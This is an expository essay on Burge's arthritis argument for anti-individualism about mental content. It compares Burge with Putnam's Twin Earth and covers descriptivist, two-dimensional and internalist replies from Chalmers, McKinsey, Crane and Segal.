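The argument depends mostly on Premise 1. An internalist will say that someone who thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh doesn't have the concept of arthritis, so he can't have beliefs about arthritis, whatever words he uses. Reviewing Burge's collected essays for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mohan Matthen estimated that Burge spent thirty pages defending the idea that people can think with concepts they incompletely understand. Matthen found this a little old-fashioned, because philosophers now take the idea for granted. In *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, Greenberg (2007) likewise credits Burge with convincing most philosophers of it.

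One reason to accept premise 1 is that the patient has many other beliefs about arthritis. If he lacks the concept, he has never believed that he has arthritis in his ankles, or that arthritis is painful. Nobody would have questioned those reports before he mentioned his thigh, and his doctor will keep relying on them afterwards.

Burge also relied on how the patient responds to correction. If he had been using "arthritis" to express a wider concept of his own, he should have told the doctor that his belief was true and that he had only worded it badly. Instead, he concedes that he was wrong to think he had arthritis in his thigh. Burge thought that a person who defers to a doctor or a dictionary in this way is willing to have others take his words in their usual sense, even if he misunderstands them.

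Reports of this kind are also very common. Burge suggested that anyone who doubts this should spend an hour with a dictionary. Looking back on the paper years later, in a passage that Silva Filho quotes in *Entendimento incompleto e racionalidade*, he said that he had discovered the thought experiments largely by noticing how many words he used without fully understanding them. He came to think that this was part of life in any complex society rather than a personal weakness. If incomplete understanding prevented people from having beliefs about a subject, we would have to withdraw many of our reports of what competent adults believe.

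Burge did not think that we should always take people's words at face value. If a man thinks "orangutan" is the name of a fruit drink and says he has been drinking orangutans for breakfast, nobody concludes that he believes he has been drinking apes. We also make allowances for slips of the tongue and for people still learning the language. Burge claimed that we ordinarily treat the patient differently from these speakers, because he is generally competent and his mistake is small. Burge did not give a rule for how large a mistake has to be before we stop taking a speaker literally.

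This defence rests on what Burge called "our actual practice of mentalistic attribution". National Tsing Hua University's *Discussion Questions for the Book Symposium on Tyler Burge’s Works* asks why a claim about the nature of mind should rest on how people talk. One answer is that the dispute is about beliefs, and "belief" is an ordinary word, so how people use it is relevant evidence. But the evidence is indirect, because people might have practical reasons for reporting one another's beliefs loosely. Burge later said that if he rewrote the paper, he would change some of its emphasis on the philosophy of language, which he called a sign of the times.

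### Two ways of reinterpreting the patient

Burge considered four ways of redescribing the patient that would make premise 1 false. They are that his mistake is really about a word, that he has a concept of his own, that he only has a belief about the disease itself, however he conceives of it, and that his belief has no definite content. The first two have had able defenders, and the internalist Gabriel Segal, in *Cognitive Content and Propositional Attitude Attributions*, starts from the arthritis case too.

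Some beliefs vary with a person's surroundings without any change in how the person thinks. Philosophers call them *de re*, Latin for "about the thing". In *Other Bodies*, Burge gave the example of Alfred, who believes of an apple in front of him that it is wholesome. If someone had replaced it with an identical-looking apple that was rotten inside, Alfred would have been wrong, but he would have been thinking the same thing about a different apple. An internalist can try to treat the patient's belief as *de re* too. On this view, the patient has a belief about one disease and his counterpart has a belief about a wider range of ailments, but they think of these in the same way, perhaps as "whatever it is that makes my joints ache".

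Burge agreed with this description of Alfred. The "that" clause is the same with either apple, since in both cases Alfred believes that it is wholesome. With the patient, however, we have to change a word inside the clause, and that word tells us how he thinks of his illness. He may believe that he has arthritis without believing that he has the disease described on page 90 of some textbook, even if that disease is arthritis.

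Burge spelled out this reply for "water". A man can hope to find water nearby without hoping to find the liquid that, according to the Bible, flowed from a rock when Moses struck it. An opponent who insists that the man's hope is about a certain kind of stuff still has to distinguish the kind from the man's way of thinking of it, because "water" and "H2O" express different ways of thinking of the same kind. Also, some beliefs are not about any particular sample, such as the belief that some glasses somewhere contain some water. The patient could likewise believe that somebody, somewhere, has arthritis in the thigh.

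The reply shows that belief reports do more than identify what a belief is about. It less clearly shows that the patient and his counterpart think in different ways. An internalist could accept everything Burge says about replacing one expression with another, but hold that ordinary reports are a poor guide to how the two men think. The two sides would then still disagree about whether to trust the reports.

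The other suggestion is that the patient is too confused for there to be any fact about exactly what he believes. On this view, when we say that he thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, we are only approximating his belief. This is surely true of some speakers, such as a small child who has just started to repeat the word.

Burge again answered by appealing to what we do in practice. In the consultation, the doctor tells the patient that his belief is false, and the patient agrees. If the belief had no definite content, there would be nothing definite to be wrong about. The accepted definition of arthritis plainly excludes the thigh, so this is not a borderline case like a plant that might be a tree or a shrub. If incomplete understanding were enough to make content indefinite, most people would also have no definite beliefs about recessions or carburettors.

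The suggestion is also awkward for internalists because whether someone's understanding of a word is incomplete depends on how other people use it. The patient misunderstands "arthritis" and his counterpart doesn't. If misunderstanding makes a belief indefinite, then the patient's belief is indefinite and his counterpart's is definite, although the two men are the same inside. An internalist can avoid this only by saying that both beliefs are indefinite. But the counterpart uses the word just as his doctor does, so it would be hard to explain why the doctor's beliefs are any more definite.

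### Contracts, sofas and brisket

The argument extends beyond medical terms, but it needs a word that a person can misunderstand slightly and still use to express beliefs, and a possible community in which the misunderstanding would be correct. A shopkeeper who thinks that contracts have to be in writing can still believe that he signed a contract last week, and a lawyer who tells him that a spoken agreement can be binding is correcting one of his beliefs about contracts. In a community that used "contract" only for written agreements, his counterpart would have beliefs about something else. Similarly, a cook can want brisket for dinner while wrongly thinking that it comes only from cattle, when butchers also sell the breast of other animals as brisket. Sawyer mentions a speaker who applies "sofa" to overstuffed armchairs as well.

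Burge pointed out that the story also works in reverse. This version starts with a patient who correctly believes that arthritis occurs only in joints, and moves him to the community that uses the word more widely. If a doctor there told him that he also had arthritis in his thigh, he would say that he hadn't known this was possible and accept the correction. In this community, he incompletely understands a concept, and that concept is not the concept of arthritis. So even a fully competent speaker's beliefs depend on how others use the word.

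Burge's argument goes furthest beyond Putnam's here, because none of these words needs a hidden nature to fix what it applies to. Putnam thought that a speaker can explain "water" by pointing at a sample and meaning whatever is the same liquid. Matthen's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews showed the limits of this method with an invented word, "n-water", for water found in North America. Nobody could teach this word just by pointing at a glass and saying "stuff like that", because water from elsewhere is also like that. Matthen thought "arthritis" was similar. It covers diseases that share only symptoms and are united by an explicit definition. The patient's words conform to that definition even though he doesn't know it.

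In *Other Bodies*, Burge concluded that facts about the individual alone can explain virtually no beliefs or similar attitudes. That is a broad claim to base on a few examples, because each new word requires its own judgement about which mistakes are tolerable. In *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, McKinsey denies that the arthritis argument comes close to establishing what its proponents claim. Burge thought his argument would also work with colour adjectives, but Wikforss concludes in *Color Terms and Semantic Externalism* that the externalist arguments fail for colour terms. Even if these critics are right, a single successful example would refute internalism as a claim about all content.

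### Why Twin Earth applies to thoughts too

In *Other Bodies*, Burge applied the same reasoning to Putnam's example. In his version, two ordinary speakers, Adam on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth, each say, "There is some water within twenty miles, I hope." According to Burge, Adam hopes that there is some water nearby, while his counterpart hopes that there is some "twater", Burge's name for XYZ, and has no hopes or beliefs about water.

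*Other Bodies* gives two reasons for this verdict. First, it would be a mystery how the counterpart had acquired the concept of water. He has never come across water or met anyone who has, and no word in his language translates our word "water". Second, if he did have the concept, many of his everyday beliefs would be false. He would be wrong every time he looked at a lake and thought it contained water. But he learned about his surroundings just as Adam did and copes with them equally well, so there is no reason to count one man's beliefs true and the other's false.

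The difference can affect whether a particular belief is true. Suppose someone tells each man, "Water lacks oxygen," and each believes it. Adam's new belief is false, while his counterpart's is true if XYZ contains no oxygen. This holds even if neither man has a particular sample in mind.

This conclusion conflicts with Putnam's comparison of "water" to indexicals such as "I" and "here". If "water" were an indexical, Adam and his counterpart could be having the same thought about different liquids, just as Alfred could have had the same thought about different apples.

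Burge objected that "water" and "here" behave differently when the speaker travels. If Adam visits Twin Earth and says that it is cold here, "here" refers to Twin Earth. Suppose "water" meant something like "the same liquid as the stuff we call 'water' around here". Then Adam, still speaking English, could point to a stream of XYZ and truly call it water. Yet Putnam held that a visitor who said this would be mistaken. One could keep the definition by tying "here" permanently to Earth, but then the reference of "water" would no longer shift with the speaker's location, which was the reason for comparing it to "here".

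Burge held that the people of Twin Earth use "water" for a different liquid because they speak a different language, not because the word is indexical. Any word could mean something else in another language. If people in India used "bachelor" for all and only male senators, that would not make the English word "bachelor" an indexical. Burge allowed that people often introduce words like "water" by pointing at a sample, but it doesn't follow that the word itself works like a pointing gesture afterwards. He also thought that "water" could refer to the same stuff in every possible world without being indexical, since a term can be rigid without being indexical. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, Putnam later gave up the indexical view.

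Burge allowed that a community could have the concept of water even if no water existed. Its members might be under a wild illusion about their lakes and rivers, but their chemical theories could still be enough to distinguish the concept of water from the concept of twater. He also thought that a person who had dealt with water directly could probably have the concept without any other speakers. But he found it incredible that someone who knew as little chemistry as Adam could have the concept in a world with neither water nor other people. In Burge's version, scientists already know the formulas, so readers can attribute the difference between Adam and his counterpart to the people around them.

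### Doubting that sofas are for sitting on

The patient doesn't know a definition that he could have found in any dictionary. In *Intellectual Norms and Foundations of Mind* (1986), Burge extended his argument to a man he called A, who has a firm grasp of his own language.

In Sawyer's retelling, A uses the word "sofa" reliably and knows that everybody says sofas are furniture for sitting on. Then he begins to suspect that sofas are really works of art or religious objects and that most people are wrong about them. He isn't dogmatic, and he proposes sensible ways to test his theory, but it is false.

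Another man, B, is the same as A inside, but he lives among objects that only look like sofas. They are works of art or religious objects, and most would collapse if anyone sat on them. The people around B know this, but B assumes that they think of the objects as furniture. Sawyer calls these objects "safos". When B begins to have doubts, he is right about the objects but wrong about what his neighbours believe. The reverse is true of A. There are no sofas in B's world and no word for them, so Burge concluded that B has no beliefs about sofas.

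The example relies on an account of where definitions come from. Speakers look at typical examples, suggest descriptions of them, and revise these when other speakers object. When the most competent speakers agree on a description, it gives the meaning of the word in their language. But it still describes the things they were looking at, and it could be wrong about them. A can therefore understand the accepted definition of "sofa" perfectly and still ask whether it is true of sofas. If he had been right, people would have had to revise the definition.

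The arthritis patient accepts the doctor's correction because he treats other people's use of the word as the standard for his own. A knows that standard and argues against it, so his willingness to defer to experts can't alone explain why his belief is about sofas. *Les expériences de Burge et les contenus de pensée* (1992) describes Burge as moving from the rules of language to norms that govern empirical terms and express theories. Burge also thought the new argument applied more widely, to any substantive concept of physical objects, events, stuffs or properties, because it is possible to have an unorthodox theory about any of them.

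Wikforss's objection to the arthritis case is much less effective here. She pointed out that a person who rejects the experts' definition might be making no conceptual mistake, but Burge had already included this in the story of A. Philosophers disagree about whether A fully understands the concept. Sawyer says that he does, since he can tell sofas from other things, and that only his theory is wrong. *Intellect and Concept* still finds in Burge's 1986 paper a kind of incomplete understanding that may be present throughout philosophical argument. Both descriptions seem possible, because a person can be good at recognizing sofas without being good at explaining what they are.

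An internalist might object that someone who denies that sofas are for sitting on has changed the subject. A's willingness to test his theory counts against this, since the tests would be pointless if he were no longer talking about the things in people's living rooms. The example is less useful for separating the community's influence from the physical environment's, because A and B live among different objects as well as different speakers. Putnam's aluminum example has the same limitation.

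### Where Putnam and Burge differ

Putnam and Burge both held that an ordinary speaker can use a word without being able to say exactly what it applies to, and that duplicates can therefore mean different things by the same word. But their examples rely on different shortcomings. Jackman's *Convention and Language* notes that Putnam knew too little about elms to tell them from beeches, whereas Burge's patient would pick out the wrong thing. Someone could accept that other people fill the gaps in a speaker's knowledge and still deny that they overrule what he believes about a word. To that extent, Burge's example requires a larger role for the community than Putnam's does.

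In his 1975 essay, Putnam said he would talk almost entirely about the meaning of words. He later protested, in the French text *Réponse à John McDowell*, that he had deliberately distinguished two senses of "psychological state" and had not meant to give the narrow one priority. Wagner (2020), in *Mind ain't in the head*, discusses what happens when philosophers extend Putnam's slogan and conclude that if meanings aren't in the head, the mind isn't either. Burge's position does not require saying this. Matthen thinks Putnam's slogan is misleading, and that on Burge's view meanings can be in the head even though facts outside it help determine which meanings they are.

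Burge came to see dependence on other people as one of several kinds of dependence. In *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (2014), an interview with Carlos Muñoz-Suárez, he said that perceptions and the beliefs based on them depend on causal relations to the physical environment, a view he had earlier defended using David Marr's theory of vision. Relations to other speakers underlie some of our understanding of concepts, especially concepts we express in language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the argument from perception most strongly supports Burge's general view, since concepts like arthritis and sofa ultimately depend on more basic perceptual concepts.

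Putnam and Burge never fully agreed about extension, the things a word is true of. Putnam counted a natural-kind word's extension as part of its meaning, while Burge was noncommittal but inclined to doubt this. Burge thought a word's meaning is something a person could understand, and that people always understand a thing from some perspective. He could make no sense of understanding a physical object "neat", without any perspective. Anyone who makes physical objects part of meaning therefore needs an account in which meaning and understanding are less closely connected.

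Putnam's four-part description of meaning already weakens the connection between meaning and understanding, because the last part is the trees themselves, and nobody has to understand those to know the word "elm". He included them so that "elm" and "beech" would differ in meaning even for someone who can't tell the trees apart. Burge can distinguish the two words without including trees in their meanings, because on his view such a speaker has two different concepts and only partly understands each. This requires that a person can have two concepts without being able to say how they differ.

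## The descriptivist reply: deference is itself a description

Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but he knew that other people could, and a descriptivist can use that knowledge. When Putnam said "elm", he may have had in mind something like "the tree that experts call 'elm'", which fits elms and nothing else. This differs from "the tree that experts call 'beech'", so his concepts of the two trees were not the same after all. On the planet where the names are switched, his duplicate has the same description in mind, but it fits beeches, because experts there call beeches "elms". On this view, Putnam is right that the two speakers refer to different trees, but a word still applies to whatever fits the speaker's description.

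Descriptivists treat "water" similarly. A woman in 1750 knew nothing about water's chemistry, but she could think of it as the stuff actually filling our lakes, which is H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. David Lewis thought that Kripke had refuted only a crude descriptivism about names, in which the descriptions list a person's famous deeds. Lewis and Frederick Kroon called the better version causal descriptivism, because its descriptions mention the causal link between a word and a thing, as in "the man my use of this name comes from". Philosophers call a description metalinguistic when it mentions a word, as with "elm".

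Frank Jackson, another defender, argued from Kripke and Putnam's own method, which was to describe imaginary cases and ask what a word would apply to. Most readers answered readily. Jackson argued that they must be guided by something they already associate with the word, and that this is the description descriptivists were looking for. If readers say that "Gödel" refers to the man who stole the proof, they were never thinking of Gödel simply as whoever proved the theorem.

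Descriptivists can also argue that causal contact alone does not settle what a word refers to. *Causal theories of reference* points out that parents who name a baby are not naming its jaw or its family, so they must have some idea of what sort of thing they are naming. Putnam himself discussed an animal that is genetically just like a dog but has a separate evolutionary history. A molecular biologist would count it as a dog and an evolutionary biologist would not. Both may have learned the word from the same dogs, so the difference seems to come from what each considers important.

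### Two ways to consider a possible world

The description "the stuff actually filling our lakes" needs the word "actually". Without it, the description would apply to XYZ in any possible world where the lakes hold XYZ, and Putnam and Kripke denied that "water" works like this. Two-dimensional semantics is a method for tracking this difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, Lewis, Jackson and David Chalmers use a general form of it to isolate a part of meaning that speakers can know without investigating the world.

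In the ordinary, one-dimensional theory, a term's intension is a function that gives, for each possible world, the things the term applies to there. Carnap hoped that differences in intension would explain why some statements are informative. But if Kripke is right, "water" and "H2O" apply to the same stuff in every possible world and so have the same intension, even though chemists had to discover that water is H2O.

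Chalmers explains in *Two-Dimensional Semantics* that the remedy is to consider each possible world in two ways. If we consider a world whose lakes contain XYZ as actual, we suppose that it is our own world and that chemists have made an enormous mistake about what the lakes hold. In that case, water is XYZ. If we consider the same world as counterfactual, we accept that our lakes hold H2O and ask what would have been true if they had held XYZ. Water would still have been H2O, and the lakes would have been full of something else.

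English marks the difference with the form of the verb. "If the lakes contain XYZ, then water is XYZ" seems true. "If the lakes had contained XYZ, then water would have been XYZ" is false, if Putnam and Kripke are right. Chalmers (2002), in *The Components of Content*, doesn't think they are obviously right, but he accepts their verdict for the sake of argument.

There are four cases, because each of the two worlds can be considered in two ways. In this table, the row gives the world that is actual and the column gives the world we are describing. The cells show what "water" applies to.

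| | Describing a world with H2O in its lakes | Describing a world with XYZ in its lakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Our lakes actually hold H2O** | H2O | H2O |
| **Our lakes actually hold XYZ** | XYZ | XYZ |

The top row represents our own situation. Because our lakes hold H2O, we use "water" for H2O whichever world we are talking about. The bottom row represents people on Twin Earth, who use the word for XYZ whichever world they are talking about. On the diagonal from top left to bottom right, the world being described is also the actual one. Those cells contain H2O and XYZ, which is what the plain description "the stuff filling the lakes" picks out in each world.

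A similar table for "H2O" would have H2O in all four cells, so "water" and "H2O" share a top row but have different diagonals. This explains how "water is H2O" can be both necessary and informative. The sentence is true all along the top row, so water could not have been anything else. But it is false in the bottom right cell, and we can't tell which row we are in just by thinking.

### Putnam's two formulas

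Putnam's formula (1′), in which each world's own sample sets the standard, gives the diagonal. His formula (2′), in which the sample in the actual world sets the standard for every world, gives the top row. Putnam presented them as rival theories. "Water" means the same in both worlds on the first theory but not on the second. A two-dimensionalist accepts both, (2′) as an account of how we talk about what might have been and (1′) as an account of how the word's application depends on which world is ours. A speaker in the XYZ-world who explained "water" as Putnam did would have her own world in mind as the actual one, so she would be in the bottom row, but the whole table would be the same for her as for us.

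Twin Earth is a planet in our own universe, so the two Oscars live in the same possible world, and neither could learn from a complete description of that world which planet he was on. Each row of the table must therefore also specify a person and a time, which philosophers call the centre of the world. Oscar1 is in the row centred on a man surrounded by H2O, and Oscar2 is in the row centred on a man surrounded by XYZ.

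Chalmers calls the diagonal content of a thought its epistemic intension, and he argues that duplicates must share it. Suppose Oscar1 and Oscar2 each think, "There is water in my pool." If either man supposed that the lakes and oceans around him held XYZ but that someone had filled his pool with H2O, he should conclude that there was no water in his pool. Chalmers thinks the two men, and a brain in a vat that matched them internally, would agree in the same way about every other situation. He therefore calls Putnam's claim that an internally determined intension cannot determine extension "only half-true". The claim holds for intensions that leave out where the thinker is, but the diagonal and the thinker's place in the world together determine what his word applies to.

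The argument requires a neutral way to describe these situations. If the description used the word "water", the two Oscars would be considering different situations. Chalmers therefore restricts it to words that mean the same thing for both duplicates, plus a few like "I" and "now". Burge thinks his argument works for almost any word, so he could doubt that enough neutral vocabulary exists. Chalmers replies that people can use even words like "computer" and "doctor" without deferring to anyone. But a reader persuaded by the cases of "sofa" and "contract" may want to see the neutral vocabulary before accepting that duplicates share this content.

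### The table for "arthritis"

The patient and his counterpart are surrounded by the same diseases, so this time the rows have to differ in how people use the word "arthritis". Chalmers assumes that the patient uses it deferentially, at least tacitly intending to use it for whatever other people use it for. The cells show what his word applies to.

| | Describing a world where people use "arthritis" only for joints | Describing a world where people use it more widely |
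|---|---|---|
| **His own community uses it only for joints** | inflammation of the joints | inflammation of the joints |
| **His own community uses it more widely** | the wider range of ailments | the wider range of ailments |

Burge's patient is in the top row and his counterpart is in the bottom row, so "I have arthritis in my thigh" is false when the patient says it and true when his counterpart does, as Burge said. The diagonal is the same for both men and picks out whatever the people around the speaker call "arthritis". If the patient learned that his doctors used the word for thigh ailments too, he would conclude that he had been right. His counterpart would give up his belief if he learned that his doctors didn't use it that way. Chalmers adds that in a community that doesn't use the word, the concept would arguably pick out nothing, or nothing definite.

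This also helps with "beech" and "Buche", which have the same meaning on Putnam's four-part account. The two words have different diagonals for Oscar, since one picks out what English speakers call "beech" and the other what Germans call "Buche". Chalmers gives the same treatment to Kripke's example of Pierre, who hears in France that "Londres" is pretty and later moves to an ugly city called "London" without realizing they are the same place. Pierre's beliefs contradict each other if we look only at the city they are about, but he is not irrational, because for all he knows Londres might be a beautiful city in India.

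Other philosophers draw such tables without accepting these conclusions. For David Kaplan, the rows are contexts in which someone uses a word with its existing meaning. "I" picks out Joe when Joe says it and Diana when Diana does, but "water" applies to the same liquid in every row. Robert Stalnaker lets the rows include worlds where people use the same words with different meanings. In one of them, "Hesperus" names Mark Twain and "Phosphorus" names George Bush. On his approach, any word has a table with varying rows, and the diagonal isn't part of what the word means.

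Stalnaker's version brings back Burge's complaint that any word, even "bachelor", could apply to something else in another language. To answer it, a descriptivist must show that deference is part of how the patient thinks of arthritis. The best evidence is that he would change his mind about his thigh if he learned that doctors used the word differently. A rheumatologist who knew exactly which condition she meant would conclude only that others used the word for something else.

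### A fear about a thigh

Burge objected that the patient's fear is about his thigh, not about a word. A man can worry that his arthritis has spread without thinking about what doctors call things. In *Other Bodies*, Burge likewise saw no reason to believe that the meaning of "water" involves any reference to the word itself.

The descriptivist can reply that the word "arthritis" only helps to identify the disease. Someone who fears that the man who phoned last night will come to the house is afraid of the man, even if he knows nothing about him except the call. The two-dimensional table also explains why arthritis would still hurt if nobody had ever named it. Once the word has picked out a disease in our world, we use it for that same disease even when we describe worlds where the word doesn't exist.

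Descriptivists have more trouble explaining how people share beliefs. A French patient may know the disease only as "arthrite", and a rheumatologist can identify it without relying on any word. If these different descriptions gave the contents of their beliefs, the two of them and Burge's patient would not share the belief that arthritis is painful. Chalmers accepts that people who share a word often have different epistemic intensions, and that the row is what they have in common. But the row depends on the community, so the belief that the doctor corrects is the kind Burge was describing.

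*Causal theories of reference* adds that it matters whom the patient is talking to. In the consulting room, he plausibly means something like "there is a disease you doctors call 'arthritis', and I think I have it in my thigh". This paraphrase sounds much less natural if he is complaining to his brother that cold weather makes his arthritis worse. Burge chose the setting in which deference is most likely. That helps the descriptivist with this example, but it also means one description may not suit all the patient's thoughts about arthritis.

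### Speakers without a description

A small child can say that her grandmother has arthritis without thinking about experts or the causal origins of words. Adults rarely think about either when they talk about elms. Stephen Schiffer raised this kind of objection against Chalmers, using the example of a boy who remembers something but may have no beliefs about what caused the memory.

Chalmers answered in his *Reply to Schiffer's "Mental Content and Epistemic Two-Dimensional Semantics"* (2002) that the boy doesn't need such a belief, as long as he could judge what his thought was about if he had the relevant information. Schiffer responded that the boy might be unable to make even this judgement. Chalmers then said that what matters is whether ideal reasoning with the boy's concepts would support the judgement. He allowed that some creatures might fall outside the realm of reasons, but thought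 an ordinary child who uses language does not.

This reply works only if descriptivists give up much of their original view. Chalmers says phrases like "the clear, drinkable liquid around here" only approximate an epistemic intension, which consists of the right answers about what a concept applies to in every possible situation. The child therefore doesn't need a description in her head, but there must be a fact about what conclusion ideal reasoning with her concept would lead to. Burge could ask what makes one conclusion right if the child would say nothing or get it wrong. If the answer is how adults around her use the word, her epistemic intension depends on her community too.

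Burge also denied that thinkers need another way to express their concepts. Adam and his counterpart on Twin Earth would explain "water" in the same words, so a descriptivist might infer that they have the same concept. Burge replied in *Other Bodies* that this follows only if each man must have words besides "water" that would distinguish his concept from every other, even in the strangest circumstances, and he saw no reason to assume this.

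### If everyone defers to everyone else

Kripke required that a theory of reference not be circular, so it can't explain a name's reference in terms that already depend on that reference. He had in mind a proposal that "Socrates" means "the individual called 'Socrates'". The name may refer to the man we call by it, but this doesn't explain how we come to call anyone by it. Donald Davidson raised the same problem for the names of trees, in a passage that *Causal theories of reference* quotes. If everyone meant by "elm" whatever other people meant by it, the word would refer to nothing.

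Descriptivists can answer that not everyone defers. Botanists identify elms by their leaves and seeds, or by comparing them with accepted specimens, and other speakers rely on the botanists. The description these speakers use must pick out the experts without already using the concept of an elm. "The people others rely on to settle what counts as an 'elm'" avoids the circularity of "the experts on elms." Davidson similarly concluded that people can divide linguistic labor only after some of them have tied words directly to things.

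This answer works for elms, but a word could stay in use after its experts have died. Suppose the last people who could recognize a certain herb died centuries ago, and everyone who now uses its name relies on someone else. The name still seems to refer to the herb. A causal descriptivist can handle this case with the description "the plant that our use of this name goes back to". The description must concern the word's actual history rather than the speaker's memory of it because, as Kripke pointed out, a speaker may be wrong about where he picked up a name.

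Burge's man who doubts that sofas are for sitting on also needs a description of this second kind. He thinks the experts are mistaken about sofas, so he can't mean by "sofa" whatever fits their definition. But he could mean "the kind of thing that people around here have been calling 'sofas', whatever it is for".

### A reply that may be too easy

The descriptivist now has a description for every example, so one may suspect that no example could count against the view. Given any theory of what makes a word refer to a thing, the descriptivist can offer "the thing that stands in that relation to my use of the word" as the speaker's description. Chalmers says that his framework is neutral between causal and descriptive theories. If a causal chain determines what "Gödel" refers to, the epistemic intension of "Gödel" will include a causal condition.

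A causal theorist can therefore accept the tables and still reject descriptivism. In her view, the name refers to Gödel because the chain leads back to him, whether or not the speaker thinks of him as the man at the other end. The description may be true of Gödel, but it does not explain why the name refers to him.

The descriptivist needs to show that the speaker's own standards make a difference. A use of "Gödel" has many causes besides Gödel, including a teacher and a textbook, and something must make him the one the name refers to. The example of the two biologists helps show this, because the same contact with dogs leads to different verdicts when people care about different things. Jackson's argument is less conclusive. People can usually tell whether a sentence is grammatical without being able to state the rules, and few would say they have a description of those rules in mind. Their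 verdicts about Gödel could likewise show that they can recognize what a name refers to without showing that a description in their minds determines it.

### McKinsey's expert without a word

McKinsey combines a deferential description with a more direct defence of internalism. He accepts that beliefs about London or water depend on things outside the believer, but denies that Burge has shown this for beliefs about arthritis in general.

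McKinsey imagines Arthur, a doctor who studies inflamed joints and whose community has no word for arthritis. Arthur has worked out the concept but has not yet named it. He believes that arthritis is painful, and this belief does not seem to depend on how anyone talks. McKinsey concludes that, even if Burge is right, someone can believe something about arthritis either by understanding the concept completely, as Arthur does, or by understanding it partly and belonging to a community that has a word for it. An internalist could then restrict her claims to people who believe something "with complete understanding".

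The example of Arthur shows that not every belief about arthritis requires a community with a word for it. But the drawback of the restriction is that it excludes the beliefs of the patient and most other people with arthritis, even their true beliefs about their own ankles.

McKinsey prefers another explanation, on which Burge's patient doesn't have the concept of arthritis. Suppose that Arthur is studying arthritis in a community that has no word for it. He describes his research to a friend, a hypochondriac, who bets that he has the same condition in his own thigh. We could say that the friend believes he has arthritis in his thigh. His community's vocabulary can't explain this, so McKinsey suggests that the friend is referring to the condition as "the one Arthur is studying". Burge's patient can refer to it in the same way, as "what doctors mean by 'arthritis'". When we say that the patient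 believes he has arthritis in his thigh, we mean that he believes, of arthritis, that he has it there. If we were reporting how he thinks of it, the report would be false, since he surely doesn't believe that he has an inflammation of the joints in his thigh.

Burge had rejected this reading because he took "arthritis" in the report to show how the patient thinks of his illness. McKinsey answered that this is what they disagree about. He is right that Burge's examples don't settle it. But his argument assumes that anyone who thinks of something as arthritis thinks of it as an inflammation of the joints, and Burge denies this.

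McKinsey also attacked Burge's reversed example, in which the patient understands "arthritis" correctly but his counterpart lives in a community that uses the word more widely. If rheumatologists voted one evening to widen the term, and everyone heard the news except one man who had gone to bed early, it would be absurd to say that he woke up without his old concept. This is convincing about the sleeper, but Burge was comparing two whole lives. The counterpart grew up among people who used the word more widely, so he never had the narrower concept to lose.

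### Why the experts matter

Descriptivists and externalists can agree that botanists help to determine what Putnam's word "elm" applies to. Descriptivists think botanists matter only because Putnam takes them to, a view that *Causal theories of reference* calls methodological individualism and attributes to Davidson. A man who insists on calling stools "chairs", and warns people that he does so, has no false beliefs about chairs, because he has decided not to follow other people's use. Burge could agree, since he wrote that a speaker's attitudes towards communal conventions seem more important than how the speaker learned a word.

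The harder cases involve speakers who have never considered whether to follow other people's use of a word. Davidson said he might call every echidna he met a porcupine, and that his word "porcupine" would still refer only to porcupines because of the environment in which he learned it. A descriptivist has to find something in such a speaker that makes other people's use relevant, such as a readiness to accept correction. If there is nothing like that, she must say his word covers echidnas too. An externalist can say that learning the word from people who use it for porcupines was enough.

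They also disagree about which part of the table gives the content of a belief. If it is the diagonal, the arthritis patient and his counterpart believe the same thing, though only one of them happens to be right. If it is the row, they have different beliefs, and the patient has the same belief as a doctor who thinks about the disease quite differently. Chalmers sees no need to choose because he thinks each is useful for different purposes.

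## The internalist reply: the patient has a concept of his own

McKinsey's version of the patient thinks about arthritis by way of his doctors' word for it. Other internalists say he doesn't need their word because he has his own concept, which differs from theirs. It covers the ailment in his thigh as well as inflamed joints, and philosophers call it the concept of tharthritis. On this view, his counterpart, who lives where people use "arthritis" more widely, has the same concept, so the two men believe the same thing about their thighs, and both are right. When we say the patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh, we borrow his word for convenience.

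This reply rejects the first step of Burge's argument, in which the patient has a false belief about arthritis. The internalist needs a good reason to reject it, since the patient himself agrees that he was wrong.

### Same dispositions, same predictions

Crane (1991), in *All The Difference in the World*, appealed to the patient's dispositions, meaning what he is ready to say and do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the argument, these are the same in both situations, so nothing about the man gives us reason to think his concepts differ between them. Burge can't dispute that the dispositions are the same, because he stipulated it in his thought experiment.

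But one of these dispositions is a readiness to accept correction from whichever doctors are around. Two tourists who are both disposed to follow their local guide will end up in different places if the guides take different routes. Likewise, the patient and his counterpart could have the same dispositions but different concepts, unless dispositions alone determine concepts, which Burge denies. Crane's argument therefore works best as a demand that Burge explain why the readiness to follow others should matter so much.

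Segal has a further reason, based on what we use beliefs to explain. If Yogi believes that orangutans are omnivorous and that all omnivores like chocolate, we can predict that he will conclude that orangutans like chocolate. Segal is interested in whatever aspect of a belief's content makes such predictions work. In this respect, the patient resembles his counterpart and not his doctor. Both men will infer that the trouble in their wrists can spread to a thigh, and both may rub the same ointment on it. The doctor would reject that inference without needing to examine the thigh.

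This is good evidence that the two men have something psychological in common that the doctor lacks, but weaker evidence about what their beliefs are true of. Segal thinks it almost beyond dispute that the patient's concept differs from the doctor's, but he is less confident that it also applies to different things. Burge could accept that the two concepts differ and still hold that the patient's applies only to inflamed joints. In that case, it would still differ from his counterpart's.

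### A bad photocopy

Segal argues for the first conclusion by developing an argument of Brian Loar's about belief reports. In one version, Mary, a rheumatologist, writes the definitive article on arthritis and then dies. Years later Bert skims it and gets the idea that "arthritis" applies to any disorder that causes aches in the muscles and joints. Later he finds a poor photocopy of part of the same article and misreads the word as "anthnitis". This time he learns from the definition that anthnitis is inflammation of the joints. He now thinks that he has arthritis in his thigh but not anthnitis, and would say that they are different things.

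Both of Bert's words trace back to Mary, who had one concept. If relying on an expert were enough to give a person the expert's concept, Bert's two words would express the same concept. Segal says they plainly don't, and that only "anthnitis" expresses Mary's concept.

The example uses a misprint to block a reply from Burge. He holds that even exact synonyms can express different concepts, because a competent speaker can doubt whether a definition is correct. He could therefore say that experts have one concept for "arthritis" and another for "inflammation of the joints". But he can hardly say that Mary had a second concept because of a word that Bert misread after her death.

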